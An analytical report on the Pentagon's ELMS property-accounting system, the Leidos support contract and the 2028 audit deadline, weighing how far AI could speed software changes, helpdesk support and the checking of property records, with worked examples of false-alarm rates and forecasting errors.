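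That majority was partly a forecast, because the Pentagon's coverage figures include opinions it expected in January and February 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026). The Navy Working Capital Fund, which handles business-like activities such as buying supplies and maintaining equipment, was one of the bodies awaiting a better result.

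Auditors also report material weaknesses, which are failures of control serious enough that a major error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The detailed account of fiscal 2025 in DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), from the Pentagon's inspector general, lists 26 of them. The total had been 28 a year earlier, according to the Department of War's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report*. Seven of the 26 concern assets:

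- inventory and stockpile materials, worth about $155 billion
- operating materials and supplies, such as ammunition and spare parts, worth about $231 billion
- general equipment and software
- buildings and other real property
- government property held by contractors
- the F-35 fighter programme
- leases

Congress has required the Defense Department as a whole to receive a clean audit opinion by 31 December 2028. Because the federal fiscal year ends in September, the department has to pass its fiscal 2028 audit to meet that deadline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has set up a task force for the audit, and the inspector general reports that Hegseth considers missing the deadline unacceptable.

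Auditors issued 2,485 notices of specific problems for fiscal 2025. Of these, 622 had come back every year since 2018, and 929 had no date for a fix. Hurst told reporters that passing the audit is "ultimately a time problem", because AI lets auditors test more data. That seems too optimistic, since faster testing would help auditors find these problems but wouldn't fix them.

The Pentagon might still pass its audit, because it has changed how auditors work. They used to concentrate on controls, such as approvals and reviews. Good controls let auditors trust the records more and count fewer items. From fiscal 2026, they were to test the balances directly by travelling to all significant bases to count inventory and examine its condition. More than 300 auditors from the Defense Contract Audit Agency are checking warehouse inventories around the world, according to Newsroom America.

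Counting property can help produce a clean audit opinion even when controls are poor. The Marine Corps got a clean opinion for fiscal 2023 with several material weaknesses still open, and GAO (2026), the congressional watchdog, found that the Corps had kept its clean opinion in each subsequent year. A clean opinion in 2028 therefore wouldn't prove that ELMS had improved, since it might only reflect enough counting. Better records could still save a lot of work, even if they aren't essential for meeting the deadline, because counting is expensive and has to be repeated the next year.

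### Contractors' property and F-35 parts

Government-furnished property is hard to audit because contractors hold it, not the agency that owns it. A contractor may keep a test machine in its factory and record it in its own system, while the agency has a separate record in ELMS. The Pentagon also has an online tool, the Government-Furnished Property Module, for recording property supplied under a contract. If the contractor scraps the machine and nobody updates ELMS, the agency's record fails the existence test. If the agency never recorded the machine, it won't discover the omission by taking inventory at its own bases.

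The Pentagon can't give a separate value for this property. DoW OIG lists it under inventory and notes that some of it is missing from the accounts. The plan for fiscal 2026 included visits to contractors' sites around the world. Those visits should find more of the unrecorded items, but keeping the records accurate will depend on contractors reporting every change and agencies entering it.

The F-35 parts are a more extreme case. In some instances the Pentagon never entered the programme's assets into an official property system, and as of fiscal 2025 it couldn't value them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025) reports that the auditors found a misstatement concerning the programme that year.

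The problem remained in November 2026, when *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported GAO's view that the department "struggles to account" for the parts. Hurst acknowledged that the books did not match the F-35 equipment in the field, and said the extra auditors were helping to fix this.

No public document shows that the missing F-35 parts belong in ELMS, but the case shows that no property system can check a record that nobody created. ELMS can warn a clerk about a suspicious price or a duplicate serial number, but finding a part that was never recorded takes a visit to the warehouse or another source to compare with, such as a supplier's delivery data.

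### What the public can learn about ELMS itself

The inspector general found that the Pentagon's official property systems often lacked controls to make sure that recorded locations, conditions and values were right. This is a serious criticism of systems like ELMS, though the report doesn't single it out.

An audit report on ELMS itself covers October 2025 to June 2026, but it isn't on the web. DoW OIG's *Transmittal of the Independent Auditor’s Report on the Enterprise Logistics Management System* (2026), a short notice dated 13 August 2026, tells readers to file a freedom-of-information request with DLA. The notice doesn't disclose the findings, so the public can't tell whether ELMS did well.

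The report follows SSAE 18, an American accounting standard for examinations of this kind. Auditors often use it when one organisation runs a service that affects other organisations' accounts, as DLA does with ELMS. One auditor can test DLA's login rules and share the results, so that each user agency's auditors don't have to repeat the same tests.

A controls report of this type usually describes the system, sets out what its controls should achieve, and gives the results of the auditor's tests. The tests might check whether people lose access when they leave, whether programmers need approval to change the software, and whether all the data reaches the accounting systems. DoW OIG listed DLA among the many contributors to the department's material weakness in access controls, but that doesn't mean the fault was in ELMS.

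Such a report typically also lists controls that the users have to operate themselves. For example, DLA can make ELMS reject a transfer that lacks the right approval, but the Air Force has to choose a sensible person to approve it. The software's auditor wouldn't normally visit an air base to check that a forklift is there. A clean report on ELMS would therefore be reassuring about the software, but it wouldn't show that the 80 million items in the system are in their recorded locations.

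The examination period ended in June 2026, about two months before the new contract probably started, so the examination probably didn't cover Leidos's use of AI under that contract. If DLA keeps to the same schedule, the next report will arrive in mid-August 2027, only about two weeks before the agency must decide whether to buy a second year. That report could show whether the controls on software changes still worked after Leidos began using AI under the contract. DLA could publish the auditor's overall opinion without details that would help an attacker.

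Errors in ELMS can spread to other systems. According to request 02239, ELMS already sends some of SOCOM's property data to Advana, the Pentagon's data platform, and SOCOM wants to send more. In request 02298, the Air Force asks for more ELMS data in a feed that runs every four hours and supports its logistics dashboards. If ELMS lists a laptop at $1, a dashboard that uses the record will probably repeat the error, and its readers may be less likely than the clerk to notice.

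### Does a better ELMS make forces readier?

Leidos expects better ELMS performance to have "direct benefits for military readiness", meaning units' ability to carry out their missions. If a truck is waiting for a new fuel pump, for example, better information from ELMS has to lead someone to make a better decision that speeds up the repair. The unit also has to need that truck for the faster repair to improve its readiness.

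There is some evidence that changes to ELMS could improve its information. In request 02245, a Navy organisation complains that staff who assign orders to warehouses can't see how much stock earlier orders have already claimed. The screen might show ten pumps when six are committed elsewhere. Adding the missing figure would help staff decide whether to send an order to another supplier straight away. But Leidos hasn't shown that its work under the new contract will fix problems like this, and making the system faster wouldn't help if it still showed the same wrong number.

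The Army found mistakes such as extra zeros in its data on buildings. One of its finance directors told Reuters that outdated property data can skew how much money a base gets for repairs. A bad record could plausibly lead to a leaking barracks roof, although she gave no figure for how often this happens.

The Air Force gives a more immediate example in request 02246. Its maintenance crews use red symbols to show the condition of equipment, with a red X for the most serious problems, but ELMS uses letter codes. The Air Force calls the lack of symbols a safety issue because operators rely on them to see equipment's condition at a glance. Adding the three symbols would affect about 12,000 users. Of all these requests, this one probably shows the most direct link between an ELMS screen and work on the ground.

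ELMS also supplies data for readiness reports. The Air Force says in request 02297 that it can't link its equipment allowances to individual property records in ELMS, which limits its ability to judge whether units have what they need. It says about 1.2 million property records need monthly readiness reporting. The link might show commanders that a unit is short of 20 radios, but the unit's readiness wouldn't improve until someone paid for the radios and a supplier delivered them.

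Making ELMS quicker to use could make its records less reliable. In request 02253, Air Force vehicle staff ask for a button that marks every job on a work order as "fully mission capable" at once. They say this would save time every hour, and it may well do so, but it would also make it easier for a mechanic to declare a vehicle fit without checking each job.

Watchdogs agree with Leidos that good records matter. DoW OIG says that accurate information on the location, custody and condition of assets supports readiness, and GAO (2025) says that reliable financial statements would "improve mission operations". Both statements are reasonable, but neither measures how much a better property system would help.

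The benefit depends on how often bad records cause delays. Suppose that one broken truck in 20 loses two days because ELMS shows a part that isn't there, and that the average repair takes 20 days. Perfect records would shorten the average by 0.1 days, or 0.5%. If the same error affected half the trucks, the gain would be one day, or 5%. DLA could replace these invented numbers with real ones by introducing a change in some units a few months before others and comparing how long their vehicles stay out of service.

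## Using AI to write, test and support the software

Leidos links AI most directly to faster software delivery, but a change to ELMS goes through many people and stages before it reaches users. A language model, an AI system trained on text to read and write prose and code, could help at nearly every stage. Whether users get the change sooner depends on which stage is slowest.

### Following one change

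Suppose an air base's catalogue gives a sealant a shelf life of 12 months when it should be 24. ELMS locks that field, so the clerk has to ask the support team for a script, a short program that changes the data directly. In request 02249, on the list from ELMS Support, Leidos names other locked fields, including the unit in which staff issue an item and the stock number. It argues that users should be able to make on screen any correction that its own team can make by script. The corrections would wait in a queue for overnight processing because some also alter stock records. Leidos expects this change to reduce the number of scripts and helpdesk tickets.

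AI would be more useful here for helping to build an ordinary editing screen than for writing these scripts, because the screen would remove the need for them. A language model could probably write most of the scripts in seconds, and Leidos could fairly call that AI-driven automation.

Anyone who wants a change fills in a form with the problem, a proposed solution and the benefits, according to ELMS Support's *Configuration Control Board*. Submitters should check the existing list for the same request. Their agency's representative on the board then signs the form, and staff called user advocates analyse the request. If the advocates approve it, a registrar gives it a number and developers review it. Request 02249 has a number, so it has apparently passed this first screening, although its status is still "New".

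AI could make the list much easier to search. For example, the Air Force's requests 02242 and 02246 both concern red condition symbols missing from the same equipment form. A model could flag the overlap and suggest combining them, but the Air Force would have to confirm that one change would meet both needs.

The configuration control board then ranks the requests. Each major user organisation has one vote, and the board is supposed to consider costs and benefits. A model could help members judge the cost by estimating how much code each request would affect. It couldn't settle whether SOCOM's unclosed rifle shipments matter more than a button that saves Air Force mechanics time every hour. The agencies have to make that choice themselves, because they have different jobs and will bear the consequences.

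Once a request is scheduled, someone has to design the change. For request 02249, the unit of issue is probably the hardest field. If a clerk changes it from "each" to "box of 10", the design has to settle whether a stock of 50 becomes 5 boxes or 50 boxes. A model could trace every screen, report and message that uses the field and list what might break. Leidos and the agencies would still have to decide who may edit the field and what happens to orders already on their way.

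Changing old rules requires particular care. ELMS permanently bars a stock number from heading a kit if staff have ever received the item as an ordinary one, even if none are left in stock. In request 02237, the Army asks for this to change but acknowledges that the rule keeps the system consistent. An AI tool could quickly find the rule in the code and delete it, but someone who knows the system would need to identify what else depends on it, such as the history of past transactions.

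The coding probably suits language models quite well. Leidos' *Senior Software Developer* (2025), a job advert for the ELMS team when the system was still called DPAS, lists C#, ASP.NET and Microsoft's SQL Server database as preferred skills. Although ELMS is two decades old, these are common tools, with plenty of public code for models to learn from. The advert also describes automated testing and continuous delivery, so at least some of the "modern software development practices" that Leidos promised in October 2026 were already part of the job in February 2025.

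A model could also write hundreds of tests, including some for awkward cases such as a clerk editing the unit of issue while a shipment is in transit. But if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in each. For instance, it might wrongly turn 50 boxes into 5 and then write a test that expects 5. Board members take part in acceptance tests before a release when needed, and they are more likely to notice that the answer makes no sense in a real warehouse.

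The release also needs security approval. A model can help assemble the evidence, but an official has to accept the risk. After that, Leidos has to write release notes, update the training and help agencies give users the right roles. AI could draft much of the text, but someone would have to check that the instructions match the software's screens.

### What one release contained

The release of 28 August 2026 gives a rough picture of the team's output before the new contract, because it came out three days before Leidos's previous order could end. ELMS Support (2026) lists changes from nine system change requests and nine bug fixes. The table shows some of the changes.

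| Request | What changed | The problem before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01085 | Clerks can prepare equipment for one person at several warehouses | Only one open issue per person, so people waited while clerks set up the next |
| 01988 | Authorised outsiders can look up who last accounted for an item, by serial number or unique identifier | ELMS lacked the Army's standard link for such searches |
| 02133 | Staff can write off certain items lost while on loan | ELMS blocked the disposal, which usually took a script to fix |
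| 02140 | Staff can attach files to many documents at once | They had to do it one document at a time |
| 02163 | Importing stock data requires a new role | Access to the import tool needed tighter security |

Request 02133 is the closest match to request 02249 because it also replaces scripts with a normal function. ELMS Support doesn't mention AI in connection with request 02133 or anything else in the release.

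Several of these changes also need action by the agencies before anyone benefits, so AI might have helped write the code sooner without getting it into use at an air base any earlier. The new warehouse feature is off by default, and an organisation has to request it. Some officers lost access to the import tool, so their agencies may have to assign the new role to someone. Under request 02257, Leidos created roles for DLA's Law Enforcement Support Office, but only in the training version of ELMS.

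Much of the team's work is invisible to users. ELMS Support (2026) describes eight pieces of work in the release of 26 June and lists no observable impact for five of them. One moved part of the maintenance software to .NET 10, a newer version of the Microsoft platform it runs on, because Microsoft was due to end support for the old version in November 2026. Support for .NET 10 ends in November 2028, so the team will have to upgrade again before the contract ends.

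Such upgrades look like one of the best uses for AI on this contract, because the software should behave exactly as it did before. That gives the team a clear test of success, and agencies don't have to agree on what the new version should do.

### Why faster coding may not mean faster delivery

Dubach (2026), a technology commentator, estimates that coding makes up 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If coding took 30 days of a 100-day job, doubling its speed with AI would shorten the job to 85 days, and even instant coding would shorten it only to 70. For ELMS, the time saved could be smaller still, because requests also wait for the board, acceptance tests and security approval.

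The Marine Corps' logistics command couldn't attach supporting papers to closed documents in ELMS, and worried about answering auditors' questions. It discussed the problem with Leidos in early March 2025, and the fix arrived nearly 16 months later, on 26 June 2026. If coding had, hypothetically, taken 10 of those 68 weeks, doubling its speed would have saved five weeks, or about 7% of the wait.

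Still, programmers' time might be the bottleneck. Request 01085, for preparing equipment at several warehouses, has a number more than 1,100 lower than request 02257, for the law enforcement office's roles, but both came out in August 2026. The newer request probably dates from February 2026 or later, so it took less than seven months. The older one must have waited much longer. There may have been too few programmers to build it, in which case faster coding would help clear the backlog. Equally, the board may have kept ranking other requests above it, or it may have been harder than setting up a few roles.

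If Leidos finished twice as many changes, board members would also have twice as many to test, presumably alongside their normal jobs. DLA could find the bottleneck fairly easily by recording when each request enters and leaves every stage, but it hasn't published such figures. Without them, outsiders would learn little about how long users wait from a claim that AI had doubled coding speed.

### How much faster AI makes programmers

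The best-known controlled study is by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, involved 16 programmers and 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

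Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog. Afterwards they still thought AI had made them 20% faster, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*, a review of controlled studies. This is a good reason to distrust any future survey in which ELMS programmers only report feeling faster.

METR ran another experiment from August 2025, with 57 programmers, newer tools and lower pay. More and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026) therefore judged the data unreliable and thought it probably understated AI's benefit, since those who refused were likely to be the ones who gained most from it. METR considered it likely that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement (quoted in Birchtree's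 *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

Some posts claimed that this second experiment showed an 18% productivity boost, but Bowley, in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rejects that as a misreading of what METR reported. A blogger called TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. These estimates are probably too low because they rely on METR's flawed data.

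The 2025 trial closely matches ELMS in one respect, because it tested people who already knew a large, mature body of code. Someone who has worked on ELMS for ten years may know where to make a fix before a model has finished reading the files. A new recruit might gain much more from a model. But the trial's tools are badly out of date, so its 19% slowdown is a poor forecast for a contract that began in 2026. I expect a real speedup from current models if Leidos can use them on the code, but the published trials don't show how large it would be.

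ELMS also differs from open-source projects in ways that could reduce the benefit. Its code isn't public, so a model can't have learned it in training, and Leidos would have to supply the relevant parts within the Pentagon's security limits. Many of its rules come from accounting manuals and supply standards. When a programmer has to spend hours finding out what the Navy means by a code, using AI to write the software faster won't save much time, though a model that could read the manuals might also shorten the search.

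Writing code quickly with AI is less useful if someone has to rewrite it. Leidos would need to review AI-written changes closely, because neat code can still break an accounting rule.

The most worrying defects in ELMS would be the ones that are hard to notice. In August, Leidos fixed a fault that left items in a Navy unit's inventory after they had been properly disposed of. Another fault kept staff from finishing the approval of a disposal if the person who started it no longer had an account. Unlike a crash, a wrong inventory can go unnoticed until the next count. Security flaws can stay hidden even longer, because a screen that shows a record to the wrong person may work perfectly for everyone else.

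Release notes are a crude way to watch for such problems. ELMS Support lists ten bug fixes for June and nine for August, probably before the new contract began. If the number rose sharply once Leidos used more AI, the AI might be causing more faults, or it might be helping the team fix old ones faster. DLA could tell the difference by recording which release introduced each fault.

### AI on the helpdesk

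Leidos also runs the ELMS call centre, where a language model could answer routine questions from the manuals. The Army has tried this on three of its business systems, which handle budgets and supplies. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) describes how the Army's Communications-Electronics Command added a chatbot to the first system in January 2026, the second in March and the third in April.

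Previously, users searched a manual, asked a colleague or submitted a ticket and waited for an analyst. Now they can ask a chatbot on the system's support portal. It answers using support material that staff keep up to date, and analysts handle the harder problems. The command wanted to cut the number of tickets and the time they took, and to raise the resolution rate, each by at least 20%.

By the end of June the chatbots had handled more than 6,800 interactions. On the first system, the average time to resolve a ticket fell from one business day before the launch to 0.71 days in March, a drop of 29%. This is encouraging, but the figures come from the command itself, and Deegan is one of its communications contractors. He doesn't give the change in ticket numbers or say how often the chatbot was right. There was also no comparison group, so a quieter month or extra staff could explain some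 of the improvement.

The average also depends on what the Army counts as a ticket. If the chatbot answered 29% of tickets instantly and the rest still took a full day, the average would be 0.71 days even though analysts were no faster. Users with easy questions would benefit, but those with difficult problems would wait as long as before.

A similar chatbot seems a sensible and fairly low-risk addition to ELMS. It could explain why a record is stuck in the table of pending transactions, or which role a user needs. In the case of request 02249, it could tell the clerk why the sealant's shelf life is locked, but somebody would still have to run the script. Letting the chatbot make the correction itself would be a much bigger step, because it would be changing official records.

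### What Leidos has shown of its own AI

Leidos has not disclosed any AI tool built for ELMS, but it has discussed AI elsewhere in the company. In February 2026 its chief executive, Tom Bell, told investors that Leidos wanted to be "the beta tester of how AI makes organizations faster and more efficient", according to Washington Technology's *Leidos seeks to be the government's 'beta tester' for artificial intelligence* (2026). Leidos plans to use AI on its own operations first and then take what works to its customers.

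Bell put a long-serving manager, Will Johnson, in charge of finding "measurable" cost reductions inside the company and passing them on to customers. Bell also said AI could help customers move money from maintenance to more valuable work. DLA can fairly judge the ELMS contract by that claim, since much of the contract seems to pay for upkeep. If AI works as Bell described, DLA should get either a smaller maintenance bill or more improvements for the same money. Washington Technology reported no savings that Leidos had already achieved this way.

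Leidos formed partnerships with Microsoft in 2023 and OpenAI in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Leidos partner to deploy AI for federal agency missions*. Under the OpenAI deal, Leidos planned to build ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tools into its core systems. Its chief AI officer, Ron Keesing, mentioned supply chain monitoring and issue detection as possible government uses, which could apply to ELMS but also to many other contracts. Edwards (2026), in *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security*, reported a further partnership in July, with the cloud company CoreWeave, to offer secure AI computing for defence and intelligence work.

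The closest public match to AI-assisted work on ELMS is a marketing piece, *Leidos and Sourcegraph AWS Customer Story* (2025). It describes how programmers working with Leidos can use Sourcegraph, a tool for searching and understanding large bodies of code, to explain code, fix bugs and write new features. Explaining old code would be valuable in a system with two decades of accumulated rules, but the piece doesn't say that the ELMS team uses the tool.

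Leidos also sells its own AI products. In September 2026 it launched AI agents for teams that respond to cyberattacks. These agents are language models with tools that let them carry out tasks in several steps. In November it introduced HeadWay Dispatch, which lets an organisation limit what its agents may do and record their decisions. Neither launch shows that agents work on ELMS.

Leidos's strongest published numbers are for patching Navy networks. It claims 93% faster patches for network devices. If that means 93% less time, a 100-hour job would take seven hours, but Leidos doesn't give the original times or explain how it measured them. It credits "automation", which need not involve AI. Patching also differs from most work on ELMS. Leidos manages more than 425,000 devices for the Navy and Marine Corps, and installing a finished patch on many similar machines is well suited to automation.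 Most ELMS changes first require people to agree on what the software should do.

Job adverts may offer a better clue to how Leidos's programmers work. For software that handles flight data in British air traffic control, Leidos sought engineers who already used AI every day, with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A fault there could be far more dangerous than a wrong shelf life, so Leidos is evidently willing to use AI on safety-critical software. The 2025 advert for the ELMS team didn't ask for any experience with AI. If a new advert for the same office in Mechanicsburg did, it would be one of the first outward signs that the programmers were putting the announcement's promise into practice.

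## Using AI on the property records themselves

Leidos does not say in its announcement that AI will read or change the records in ELMS. Its programmers could deliver everything it promises without giving a model access to those records. But the phrase "streamline processes" could cover such use, and DLA wants AI in much of its daily work, so someone may well propose it before the contract ends in 2031.

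### Rules, predictions and agents

Suppose a clerk has recorded a new laptop at $1. Fixed-rule automation could catch this with a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "flag any laptop under $100". The rule does the same thing every time, and anyone can read it to see why it flagged a record. But it would miss a $1,200 laptop recorded at $120.

Statistical prediction learns from past data. A model could compare a laptop's recorded price with those of thousands of other laptops and score how unusual it is. It would probably catch the $120 laptop without anyone writing a rule for it, but it would also flag some unusual prices that are correct.

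An AI agent could go further by searching the Pentagon's contract archive, opening the invoice, reading the price and entering it in ELMS. It could handle invoice layouts that no programmer had planned for. But it is also the hardest of these tools to test, because it may do the same job differently each time.

The catalogue import the Air Force has requested would deal with the $1 laptop without AI. A plain data link like this is better than AI whenever another system already holds the value in machine-readable form and both systems use the same identifier. It copies the value exactly, including any mistakes, and costs very little per record, but the owners of both systems have to agree on a format and maintain it.

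The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) already runs such links on a huge scale. The *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 DLA Annual Report* reports more than 13 billion transactions for the agency's message exchange, the Defense Automatic Addressing System, and at least 189 programming interfaces that let other systems exchange data with it. AI is worth considering for tasks the links can't do: reading free text and scanned papers, comparing lists that share no identifier, and making predictions.

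### Matching an item to its catalogue entry

When a fuel pump arrives at a base, a clerk has to link it to the right stock number. The box and invoice may provide a part number and a few words of description. Software can first look for an exact match on the manufacturer's code and part number. If it finds none, a statistical model can convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and pick out the ten closest catalogue entries. A language model could then compare those ten with the invoice and propose one. The clerk accepts or rejects the suggested stock number.

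A model's typical error is to match an item to a similar but wrong catalogue entry. The descriptions of a 12-volt and a 24-volt pump are almost identical, for example, but a mechanic can't swap the pumps. The catalogue entry also covers hazards and demilitarisation, so a wrong match could lead disposal staff to pass on intact an item they should have destroyed. If the right entry doesn't exist yet, the model will pick a wrong one unless it can answer "none of these".

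### Spotting suspicious records

Software can compare a record with similar ones and list the records for a person to check. It should apply fixed rules first because they are easy to run. To find duplicates like the Army's phantom trucks, it can treat every letter O in a serial number as a zero and then look for repeats.

A statistical model can flag suspect records that no rule covers. One simple method calculates the median price of 500 similar laptops, say $1,200, and how far prices typically are from it, say $100. A laptop recorded at $1 is about 12 times the typical distance from the median, so it goes to the top of the list of suspect records. A rugged laptop correctly recorded at $5,000 does too, which is a common kind of false alarm.

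A worse failure occurs when most of the records share the same mistake, because the model learns what is normal from those records. If clerks had entered $1 for 300 of the 500 laptops, the median would be $1, and the model would flag the correct prices instead.

### Reconciling two systems that disagree

A contractor might list 1,000 machines that it holds for the government, while ELMS has a record for a press that matches none of them exactly. The press may be on the list under a mistyped serial number, or it may be missing.

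If both systems use the unique item identifier, ordinary software can join the lists, and only the records left unmatched need judgment. For those, a standard statistical method starts with the odds that any two records describe the same machine and adjusts them for each field that agrees. In an invented example, the starting odds for one of the contractor's machines are 1 to 999. If the model name agrees in 95% of true pairs and 2% of false ones, a matching name multiplies the odds by 47.5. If the site agrees in 90% of true pairs and 10% of false ones, a matching site multiplies them by 9. The chance of a match is still only about 30%. If the serial numbers differ by a single character, which happens in perhaps 4% of true pairs but only one false pair in 10,000, the odds increase another 400-fold and the chance exceeds 99%.

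That result assumes that near-identical serial numbers are rare among different machines. But if the government bought ten presses together, their serial numbers probably run in sequence and differ by one character. The method could then merge the records of two real machines with high confidence, leaving one of them unrecorded.

A correct match shows only that the two records describe the same press. If ELMS lists it in Building 12 and the contractor lists it in Building 14, copying either value into the other system will end the disagreement, even if that value is wrong. An agent could look for evidence of the press's location, such as a recent repair order from Building 14, but if it finds none, someone has to check in person.

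### Forecasting demand and repairs

ELMS logs hours of use and repairs, which a model can use to predict what will break. If a base has 40 forklifts that each run 50 hours a month, and a hydraulic pump lasts 1,000 hours on average, the base should expect to need two pumps a month. If failures are random, it will need more than four in about 5% of months, so starting each month with four pumps seems reasonable. The model would output the expected number, a range around it, and perhaps a suggested order.

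Now suppose mechanics log only half of the hours at this base. A model that applies the usual failure rate to the logged hours predicts a need for one pump a month and recommends stocking three. With that stock, the base will run out in about 14% of months, almost three times as often as planned. Forecasting models typically fail because the records are incomplete, even though the mathematics is sensible, or because conditions change, for example when a unit deploys and uses its vehicles twice as heavily.

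Poor planning is a real problem, as the Army's stock of parts for its M88 heavy recovery vehicle shows. *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts* (Minadeo, 2025) reported the Pentagon inspector general's finding that the Army held M88 parts nobody was asking for, and too many of some others, while running short of certain essential ones. A forecast might have helped, but the inspector general's remedy was a better process for reviewing the stock. The Army would have needed that process even with AI, because a forecast saves money only if someone acts on it.

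### How many false alarms?

A detector that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. In this invented example, an agency has one million records, of which 20,000 contain an error. The detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct records.

It therefore finds 18,000 errors and misses 2,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980,000 sound records, or 49,000, so staff receive 67,000 flags, of which 27% are actual errors. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 5,600 hours, or roughly three people's work for a year.

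The assumed error rate of 2% is plausible. In fiscal 2025, the Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) annual stock counts found 96% accuracy for Air Force stock, 98% for the Marine Corps and 99.3% at three Navy shipyards. But those counts were done in DLA's distribution network, not in the units that use ELMS, and a count doesn't test every field in a record.

The agency can set the detector to flag only the records it scores as most suspicious. The table adds two of these stricter settings, which are also invented.

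| Setting | Errors found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 5,600 hours | 2,000 |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 14,000 | 9,800 | 59% | 2,000 hours | 6,000 |
| Strictest: catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8,000 | 980 | 89% | 750 hours | 12,000 |

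The best setting depends on how much it matters to find one more error. Going from the strictest setting to the middle one takes about 12 more minutes of work for each extra error found, and going from the middle one to the loose one takes 54. An agency should be willing to spend 54 minutes to find a missing rifle, but not to correct the price of a chair, so it makes sense to use a loose setting for weapons and a strict one for furniture.

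For all 80 million items that Leidos counts in ELMS, the loose setting would create about 447,000 hours of checking, or a year's work for about 250 people. The strictest setting would need about 33 people. Most of that work would fall on the agencies, which are responsible for the records, so a tool that costs Leidos little to run could be expensive for them. The agencies would also want ELMS to record which flags a person had already dismissed, or the same 49,000 false alarms might come back in the next run.

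Letting the software correct whatever it flags, without review, could leave the agency with more bad records than it had at the start. Suppose the software repairs every real error it flags but spoils every sound record it flags. On the loose setting, the number of bad records would rise from 20,000 to 51,000. On the strictest setting, it would fall to about 13,000. Under these assumptions, automatic correction reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are real.

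Even then, the errors the AI's corrections add are worse than the ones they remove. A wrong flag wastes five minutes, but a wrong correction can last until the next physical inventory, up to three years later. A wrong price can remain even after that, because the person with the scanner checks only that the laptop is there. Wrong corrections are also harder to notice. Someone will eventually question a price of $1 because it looks like a placeholder, but a false price of $1,150 looks fine to the clerk and the auditor, and the detector is unlikely to flag it the next time it runs.

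### What DLA already does with AI

In March 2025, DLA had more than 55 AI models "in various stages of production, testing and use" for tasks such as planning demand and monitoring supply chain risks, according to *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025). The agency was also exploring over 200 possible uses. Nextgov/FCW's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) repeated the figure of 55 that November. The count includes models still in testing, so the number in use could be far smaller.

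The figures for automation in DLA's purchasing are firmer. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 lists 3.9 million orders, 94% of them automated. About 90% were delivery orders under long-term contracts, which took less than a day. The other 6%, around 245,000 orders, needed a person to make the award. DLA's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, told Nextgov/FCW that the next step was to keep orders automated "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it". Most of this automation is probably rule-based software, and AI would handle the orders that the rules can't. ELMS could sensibly divide its work the same way.

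The Defense Logistics Agency also lists 182 active "bots" and 254,000 hours saved. A footnote dates its performance figures from 2019, so the hours could be a total for several years. But they probably cover one year, because the 3.6 million automated purchasing actions listed beside them are close to the number of automated orders in fiscal 2025 alone (94% of 3.9 million, or about 3.7 million). If they do cover one year, the hours saved equal the work of about 140 full-time staff. The agency doesn't explain how it measured the hours or whether it subtracted the time people spend fixing the bots' mistakes.

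At least 49 of the bots use robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from one screen to another. DLA built these 49 in response to 13 audit findings and expects them to eliminate 118,000 hours of work a year. The forecast suggests that simple automation can help with audits.

*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, September 2026) reported that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at DLA. That number is suspiciously close to 182. DLA may have built almost 200 new agents in a year, or it may have added language models to its existing bots, or people may now be using a more fashionable name for much the same software. This matters for ELMS because a good record with fixed-step bots would be weak evidence that agents can safely edit property records.

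The annual report mentions AI that detects data problems and traces where data came from, which is the closest reported use to checking ELMS records. The Defense Logistics Agency credits the AI with promoting standard data but doesn't publish how many problems it found or what share were false alarms. With those two numbers, anyone could redo the worked example with real figures.

DLA at least has a target for its forecasting. Its "Drive to 85" initiative aimed for 85% accurate demand forecasts for weapon systems by the end of September 2026. That percentage means little without a definition of accuracy. If DLA predicts demand for 100 units each of two parts, and customers order 50 of one and 150 of the other, the predicted total is exactly right but the forecast for each part is off by 50 units.

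### Plans for fiscal 2027

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) puts data before AI in *Director's Intent*, its guidance for the current fiscal year. In it, Lieutenant General Mark Simerly tells staff to collect data once and use it across the agency, with a named owner and measurable quality for each dataset. DLA will then rebuild its main processes with AI inside them, while "anchoring human judgment where it is most important". Simerly expects the result to include visibility of supplies across the whole supply chain, and predictions based on them. That order is sensible, but the guidance sets out aims, reports no results from AI, and doesn't mention ELMS.

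A new office, the Agency Transformation Center, started work on these plans on 15 July 2026 and will close after 18 months. One of its first projects is to let staff see stock in every DLA warehouse on one screen, down to the bin. Its director, Major General Stephanie Howard, acknowledged that DLA already had this information but that people had to open several systems to find it (quoted in Goulait, 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). So most of the early benefit should come from putting the data in one place. Howard describes a further step in which agents work in the background and flag things that need attention.

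She also hopes to add data from the military services. ELMS would be an obvious source, but DLA hasn't announced a plan to use it.

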